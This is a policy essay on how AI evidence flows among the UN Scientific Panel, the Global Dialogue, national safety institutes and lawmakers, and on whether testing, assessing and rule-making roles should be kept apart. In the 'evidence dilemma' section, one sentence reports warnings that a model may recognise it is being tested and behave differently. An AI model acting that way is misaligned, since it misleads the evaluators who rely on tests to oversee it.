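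The UN General Assembly told the Panel to present its report but did not tell the Dialogue to do anything with it. In the climate talks, governments negotiate conclusions about an IPCC report, and when they failed to agree in Katowice, everyone could see who had objected. A government in Geneva could ignore the Panel without anyone noticing. The one clause on taking the Panel's work into consideration is about capacity-building, and it only "encourages" UN agencies to do so.

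The resolution does not mention the safety institutes, and the four areas of work that the Network's members agreed on in San Francisco do not include reporting to a scientific panel. An institute that wants the Panel to know about a result can publish it, but with no guarantee that any of the 40 members will read it.

UN agencies have a stricter duty to inform the Dialogue than the testers do. In December 2025 the General Assembly completed a review of the UN's work on the information society and asked a working group of agencies to map their AI capacity-building programmes and report to the Dialogue. The group presented its figures on 7 July, according to the United Nations transcript. It found 623 initiatives, only 87 of which involved more than one UN body. The request shows that governments can create a duty to report to the Dialogue, but they have not created one for test results.

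The most promising informal link is an offer at the end of the July report, where the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Climate negotiators used a similar route when they asked the IPCC for its report on 1.5 °C. Governments could, for example, ask the Panel which cyber tests best predict real attacks, which would give the Panel a reason to ask the institutes for their results.

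However, the resolution has no procedure for setting such a task, and it is unclear whether one country could set one or the whole Assembly would have to agree. A government could also try to keep the Panel away from one subject by requesting work on others, so the Panel's members would need to be able to refuse requests.

Governments already say what interests them. Bengio said that when he and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June, member states asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and the difficulty of acting alone (United Nations transcript). He did not mention any questions about test results.

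### Straight into national law

Lawmakers can use a scientific assessment without waiting for an international forum. In the discussion summarised by Brookings, participants said that California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires reports on incidents in four categories of risk, and that these provisions draw on the Safety Report and on a report the state had commissioned. The Safety Report divides risks into misuse by people, malfunctions of the AI itself, and systemic risks such as harm to the labour market. Participants also said that these three categories appear in Chinese AI law and guide further work on tracking the risks.

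Brookings does not name the speakers, and a comment at a private meeting is weaker evidence than the text of a law. But the account is plausible, because a legislator who has to define "AI risk" will naturally look for an existing list. If the account is right, lawmakers in California and China borrowed from the same report without negotiating with each other.

The negotiators borrowed the scientists' risk categories, which define what a company should look for but not how bad a result must be before it has to act. The scientists' doubts tend to get lost. The Safety Report can explain that the evidence is strong for one risk and thin for another, but once both risks are in the law, a company has to report both.

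Regulators also influenced testers in the case of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Network's July guidance referred to the code, so the testers were taking account of a rule that regulators had already made. The European AI Office can also pass on what it learns from other testers in the Network to European companies through its enforcement work, without going through a panel or a UN meeting.

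Germany's planned institute will also report to its own government. This route is quick because one parliament can act on a result without the consent of 192 other countries. It works much less well for countries with no testers and little influence over the companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. These countries depend on the slow international route, which has delivered few results so far.

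National laws can also diverge. Participants in the Brookings discussion worried that different methods of reporting incidents would make it hard to compare risks between countries. New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident for this reason. An international forum could help more governments coordinate theirs.

### How far behind is the evidence?

| | How often | In 2026 |
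|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | Several a year from the leading developers | Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 in June, among others |
| Safety Report | About once a year | February |
| G7 leaders' summit | Once a year | 15–17 June |
| UN Panel's annual report | Once a year | 1 July, with data up to May |
| Global Dialogue | Once a year, for up to two days | 6–7 July |
| UN Panel's thematic briefs | When members think them necessary | September |

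The Panel worked quickly for such a body, publishing figures that were only a few weeks old. Even so, Ressa told reporters that in this field May "already feels like a while ago". The wait between reports is a larger problem, because the next one is due in May 2027. If METR's recent trend continues, by then agents will be able to complete software tasks about six times as long as those in the July report.

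The American restrictions on two Anthropic models began on 12 June. At the Panel's launch on 1 July, an Al Jazeera reporter mentioned that the government had restored access the night before. The whole episode fell between the end of the Panel's data and the start of the Dialogue. The G7 leaders happened to meet during the restrictions, so they could discuss them while they were still in force.

Since May, OpenAI's models have also gone from failing AISI's hardest cyber range to solving it. The Panel's annual report cannot cover this until next year, but a thematic brief could do so sooner. Specialists were already discussing the break-in at Hugging Face on 23 July, and the Panel published its brief on the incident two months later. Two months is fast for 40 scientists in 37 countries, but a company can release another model in that time.

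### The evidence dilemma

The Panel explains this problem mainly through the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting for proof that may come too late. Ressa argued at the launch that governments normally act under uncertainty, but that AI differs because some mistakes may be irreversible.

Employment is a good example. Bengio explained that a study of AI's effect on jobs takes one or two years, by which time the models it covers are old. Economists also reach different conclusions because they disagree about what AI will be able to do in a few years. He thought institutions such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had earned their good reputation by waiting for strong evidence, but that the same caution might not suit AI.

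He answered, according to the United Nations transcript, that decisions should be "robust" to several possible futures. Progress might stop next month or continue at its present exponential rate, and nobody knows which. A government that hires people who understand how to test models can benefit in either case. A government that redesigns its whole tax system because it expects machines to replace most workers is betting on one future.

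But the dilemma is not equally severe for every risk. Economists cannot measure how a model affects employment until firms have used it for a while, so that evidence is bound to come late. A tester with early access can find out before a model is released whether it completes a simulated cyberattack. When such a result reaches other governments too late, it is mostly because of secrecy and the lack of any duty to share it, both of which governments could change. The Panel's general wording makes this delay sound harder to avoid than it is.

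Early tests also have limits. Both assessments warn that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Success on a simulated network also does not show how many criminals will attempt the same thing, or how well real companies will defend themselves. Governments that act on a test result still face uncertainty, though less than they would without it.

The EU set a much higher standard in Geneva. It said in its statement that governments can safely base policy only on evidence that is rigorous, independent, peer-reviewed and internationally validated. Taken literally, this would worsen the dilemma, because peer review and international validation can take longer than a model stays current. The Panel's own July report, which the EU praised in the same statement, had not been through outside review. The EU presumably did not mean the standard literally, since it also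 called for "timely information-sharing" about frontier AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests more realistic tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and continued measurement after release. For instance, companies could share anonymised data on how people use their models, and the EU will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Usage data could reveal a problem early, but developers hold it and have no common standard for sharing it safely. Incident reports are easier to require, though a regulator receives them only after something has gone wrong.

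## Is mixing the roles a fault or an advantage?

Few rules require the AI bodies to pass evidence to one another, so it moves mainly through publications and people who work for two bodies at once. Strictly separating the roles would stop some of these people from working for both. Whether separation is worth this loss depends on how much damage mixed roles have caused, in AI and in older fields.

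### What harm have mixed roles done?

A tester that also bargains for its government has a reason to shade its results. If a minister is trying to attract an AI company, the ministry's institute might describe a bad result gently or choose an easier test. The American centre, which must also defend American interests abroad, has a different documented problem. It reportedly stopped publishing findings on frontier models, which does not falsify anything but leaves other governments just as uninformed. Outsiders would struggle to detect shading because testers keep many of their tasks and methods secret, so the absence of a scandal would be weak evidence that shading is not happening.

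The World Health Organization (WHO) both judges the evidence on an outbreak and advises governments how to respond. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) cites undue corporate influence on the WHO during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic as an example of capture, in which an outside interest gains influence over a public body. The pressure came from companies, not negotiators, so the case shows only that a body whose advice affects spending will attract people who want to change that advice.

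Another fear is that scientists who recommend policies will lose the support of governments that disagree, but neutrality did not secure American support for either the UN Panel or the IPCC. The United States voted against the Panel's members before the Panel had published anything, and it withdrew from the IPCC, which avoids recommending policies.

The IPCC's 1.5 °C report comes closest to a real example of mixing the roles. In *Part V* of a book on the IPCC edited by De Pryck and Hulme (2022), Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist argue that the IPCC compiled less evidence than usual for this report, because few studies existed, and did more to formulate policy proposals. The four governments that refused to "welcome" the report may have disliked its prescriptive tone, but they had at least as much reason to dislike the emissions cuts it described.

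The drawbacks of duplicated work are easier to show. Cihon and colleagues point out that when many organisations work on AI, each has to hire machine-learning experts, who are scarce, and civil society groups struggle to pay to attend meetings around the world. Environmental law has the same trouble with its hundreds of treaties, some of which have worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on an amendment, in Kigali, to correct this.

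Most of the UN's hundreds of AI capacity-building initiatives involve only one UN body. That does not show how many are duplicates, but with so many separate projects, some very likely overlap.

### Do the facts come first?

Strict separation of the roles is based on what scholars call the linear model of science advice, in which scientists settle the facts and politicians then decide what to do about them. Maria Ressa's remark that the prescribing would happen "next week in Geneva" fits this model closely.

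Lidskog and Sundqvist think it describes the IPCC badly. They call the usual history far too simple, because many things besides knowledge influence climate policy and researchers find it hard to tell cause from effect. In that history, the first assessment led to the climate convention, the second to the Kyoto Protocol, the third to an interest in adaptation, the fourth to the 2 °C target and the fifth to the Paris Agreement.

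They also report an earlier study that reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that neither the convention nor the Kyoto Protocol would have been possible without the IPCC. Its indirect evidence was that the fossil fuel industry paid lobby groups to find weaknesses in the IPCC's reports. The two views are compatible, since a report can be necessary for a treaty without being enough to produce one.

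Politics also sometimes comes first, as it did with the 1.5 °C goal and the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

The linear model can also hide political choices in apparently neutral work. The 1.5 °C report described "pathways", sets of measures that would keep warming to the limit, and selected four as illustrations. According to Lidskog and Sundqvist, many of the pathways relied on nuclear power or on burning plants for energy and capturing the carbon dioxide, a method nobody had tried on a large scale. All four illustrations assumed that economies could keep growing while their energy use and emissions did not, and none included radical changes to the economic order. The IPCC did not recommend any of the four, but a minister who reads them will probably choose among them, so selecting them gave the IPCC some influence over the choice.

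AI assessments are selective in the same way. Someone who reads only about risks in the Safety Report may conclude that restraint is the sensible response, although the report does not recommend it.

A panel that avoids every controversy, however, may become irrelevant. David Victor, who led a chapter team for the IPCC's fifth assessment, argued in 2015 that the IPCC's search for consensus had made it largely irrelevant to climate policy. That was too harsh, because governments copied an IPCC figure into the Glasgow Climate Pact six years later. But his warning is fair for the UN Panel, since delegates in Geneva agreed on four points that hardly anyone would dispute.

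Lidskog and Sundqvist want the IPCC to give policy advice and to use more social science. They accept that this could cause controversy, because few governments would welcome an international panel evaluating their policies. Such controversy would be even riskier for the UN Panel than for the IPCC, because the General Assembly will soon review whether the Panel should continue.

*Governing Emerging Technologies Globally*, a conference abstract by Olugbade and McCarthy, extends the critique to AI. It notes research which holds that panels of this kind are inherently political because they sit between science and government, and adds that the concentration of AI in private companies raises further questions about power. This seems right, and it is a good reason to publish who chose a panel's members and questions. But it is a weak argument for letting the same people test models, assess the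 evidence and negotiate the rules, since most countries keep judges out of parliament even though judges have political opinions too.

### When do governments use advice?

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied why decision-makers use some research and ignore the rest. They compared cases in water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries, and found that useful advice needs three qualities:

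- It is credible if its users believe that it meets scientific standards.
- It is relevant (the paper's word is "salient") if it bears on a decision they have to make and arrives in time.
- It is legitimate if they think the process was fair and took account of their values and concerns.

These are judgements by the audience, so the same report can be credible in London and suspect in Nairobi.

Advice that falls below a threshold on any one of these qualities will probably fail, however well it does on the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had credible scientists, but it addressed questions that the biodiversity convention's members did not care about, and they largely ignored it. In the IPCC's early years, developing countries doubted that its process was fair.

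Improving one quality can damage another. Officials who help to plan a study make it more relevant, but outsiders may then suspect political bias. Scientists who work in isolation avoid that suspicion, but may answer questions that don't matter to officials. Inviting more groups makes the process fairer, but can shift the study's focus so far that some of the original users lose interest. Sometimes the qualities improve together, as when researchers from poor countries bring knowledge that a panel lacked and also make it more representative. Cash and colleagues admit that they have "yet to identify a successful formula" for balancing these qualities.

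Their best example comes from south-west Nebraska, where farmers pump water from a shrinking aquifer. Farmers and state officials posed questions for a computer model, such as what would happen if the district capped pumping or farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal and university scientists built the model and had other scientists review it. Local technicians measured the wells. The manager of the water district and a county adviser carried questions and answers between the groups, and each was accountable to more than one side. In parts of Texas without such go-betweens, local managers were ready to limit pumping but had no credible model to persuade their voters.

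Everyone in Nebraska talked to everyone else but kept their own roles. The farmers chose questions but had no say over the geology. This fits the follow-up paper, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), which concluded that effective systems help people communicate, translate and mediate across the boundary between knowledge and action. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* used the same three criteria, with "quality" in place of credibility, so the idea has spread beyond farming and fisheries.

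The AI assessments make different compromises. The AISI staff in the Safety Report's secretariat know what model tests can and cannot show, which probably makes the report more relevant. But governments without their own institute may wonder why one country's testers have so large a part in it. The UN Panel has a better claim to legitimacy because its members come from 37 countries, but it put its credibility at some risk by publishing its first report without outside review.

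### Involving users early

The IPCC has more experience of this problem than any other panel. Hughes and colleagues examined what a new panel could learn from it, using interviews and discussions with 14 people who had worked in the IPCC or studied it, and more than 40 interviews from Hannah Hughes's earlier research. Their main advice is that those who will have to act on a panel's findings should help design the panel and then take part in its assessments.

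This works partly because officials learn by taking part. An official who has to comment on a draft must read it, ask colleagues in other ministries about it and work out what it means for the country. By the time the report appears, the government has some "ownership" of it.

Government approval of the IPCC's summaries also brings in politics, because many of the delegates who approve them also negotiate at the UN climate talks. Hughes and colleagues describe countries working during approval in groups that resemble the blocs in those talks. Some participants therefore suggested that governments could approve the outline and review the drafts but not approve the summary, so that its authors would decide the final text.

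A sequence like this would avoid some of the conflict that Cash and colleagues found. They describe how regional groups of people with a stake in the findings first helped set the agenda for the US National Assessment of Climate Change, and selected experts later did the analysis.

The UN Panel could do something similar before its next report is due in May 2027, by asking governments which decisions they face and asking the safety institutes which of the resulting questions a test could answer. Even an outline can lead to disputes, as the IPCC has found, but outsiders can notice a missing topic more easily than a softened finding. The evidence for early involvement comes largely from IPCC insiders and scholars, who may value the process more than a busy finance minister would.

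### Many bodies or one?

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) defend overlap more broadly in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the founders of OpenAI had called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate advanced AI. Kerry and colleagues reply that consolidation is premature because the technology changes too quickly and governments want different things from it. They prefer a "network of networks", modelled loosely on the internet, where traffic takes another path if one connection fails.

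Their main example is the G7. In 2016 Japan proposed that the group study AI, and the work went to the OECD, which turned it into the 2019 principles. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the G7 launched the Hiroshima Process within about six months. About 50 other governments then joined a "friends group" to support it, and the OECD built the reporting framework. A small group of rich countries could agree quickly, and larger groups could adopt the result later.

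Figures from Cihon and colleagues support the point about speed. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force.

But the comparison unfairly favors the network, because a voluntary code requires much less of governments than a treaty does. A single central negotiation can also move quickly, as the one on the UN climate convention did.

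The second part of the network argument is that overlapping efforts are "natural experiments" in which some will succeed, others will fail, and everyone can learn from the difference. This would be an advantage if somebody measured the results, but the UN Panel found that such measurement is rare.

Kerry and colleagues also expect connections to become more valuable as they multiply. The number of possible links grows faster than the number of bodies:

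possible links = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Six bodies have 15 possible links between them, and twelve have 66. Somebody has to maintain each link, and most links among the six main AI bodies depend on goodwill.

When there are several forums, supporters of a good idea that is blocked in one can take it to another. In 2019 the United States blocked the Franco-Canadian plan for an AI panel at the G7, and the plan's supporters took it to the OECD, where a weaker version survived. But powerful countries can also use the choice of forums to avoid one they dislike. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich states moved talks on intellectual property from one UN agency to another and finally to the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing countries. They note that the United States led most of the successful moves of this kind.

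Cihon and colleagues do not think one central body would necessarily be better. It would be slow to create and might fail to adapt. Lobbyists would need to win over only one institution, although having many institutions favours those who can afford to attend every meeting. A central body would also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. For example, negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States has since left. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps.

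By those standards the AI network has a mixed record. Its members borrow one another's definitions, and the Safety Report dropped several subjects partly to complement the UN Panel. The network has been slower to close gaps, such as the lack of any duty on testers to inform the Panel, and because it has no centre, nobody is responsible for noticing them. Kerry and colleagues therefore explain how principles spread more convincingly than how evidence spreads.

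Their argument also defends a different kind of overlap from the one that worries supporters of strict separation. Several bodies can do similar jobs even if no single body is allowed to do two, just as a city can have many newspapers and courts without letting editors sit as judges.

### Anchors, hooks and a conductor

If the bodies stay separate, people at least need to know how their work connects. In 2026 the Partnership on AI published draft tools for this purpose. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work. A "stack" sorts documents by how abstract they are. Its layers, which grew from eight to 15 between 2020 and 2025, are finer divisions than the three layers of assessment, testing and norm-setting. A "map" sorts the same documents by subject, such as safety or transparency.

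The third tool traces connections between documents. An "anchor" is a document that others build on, and a "hook" is one that attaches to an anchor from another layer or subject. The same document can be both. For example, the Hiroshima reporting framework is an anchor for tools that identify and manage risks, and a hook where it connects to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. AI specialists who discussed the draft in April thought that the OECD's principles and its definition of AI came closest to a universal anchor.

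A good map of this kind would save work. A company that has followed the American risk management framework could use it to see how much of the G7 code it already meets. Some of the specialists argued that reconciling overlapping rules is hardest for small organisations and public agencies, which have few lawyers.

They also warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many documents become foundations that the word "anchor" is no longer useful. A fixed map of which institution does what would also soon be misleading, because institutions change roles. Their example was a safety institute that starts by looking out for future risks and later moves into enforcement.

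Tanner and colleagues record a dispute over whether technical standards should address human rights. One participant argued that standards get their strength from not being political, and that adding human rights requirements would erode the consensus they need. Another replied that the people who write standards must pay attention to human rights law. A third said that computer systems can be interoperable, meaning that they exchange information, while laws need only be compatible, meaning that different rules can coexist. Confusing the two lets someone present a contested political choice as a technical necessity.

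The framework maps documents, so it can show that one text builds on another, but not whether a test result reached the scientists who needed it or whether the testers had a reason to hold it back.

Some hope that the UN will connect the bodies working on AI. A speaker in the July discussion summarised by Brookings thought its most plausible role was "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating existing institutions instead of writing new frameworks. This role suits the Dialogue, which cannot adopt binding rules. It might also be easier for the United States to accept, since the American government opposes new oversight bodies. But the other institutions would have to follow the UN's lead, and it has trouble coordinating even its own agencies' AI projects. It could start small, for example by keeping a public list of what each body is studying.

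### Which overlaps are worth keeping?

Overlap helps when two groups do the same job independently, because one may catch what the other missed. Suppose that each reviewer of a report misses one error in five. If the reviewers work independently, the chance that both miss the same error is:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If two reviewers each miss one error in five, and their misses are independent, both would miss the same error one time in 25. But if the second mostly relies on the first, the chance that both miss it stays close to one in five.

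The Network's first joint exercise is a good example of this kind of overlap. Three institutes tested the same model, so if one had got a strange score, the others could have looked for the reason. Joint testing costs more than a single test, but it is worth the money. The two scientific assessments provide a weaker check because they are less independent of each other.

Mixing roles does harm when a body's second job gives it a stake in the result of its first. The clearest example is the American centre, which has to test models and also resist foreign regulation. A finding that an American model is dangerous would give other governments a reason to regulate it. The centre's staff may be honest, but foreign readers know that every alarming result makes it harder for the centre to resist regulation.

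The EU's AI Office has a double role as tester and regulator, but this is less worrying because a company can challenge a fine in court, where judges can examine the evidence. Outsiders cannot challenge a test in this way if the American centre never publishes it. The US government could remove most of the conflict by moving the centre's advocacy to diplomats.
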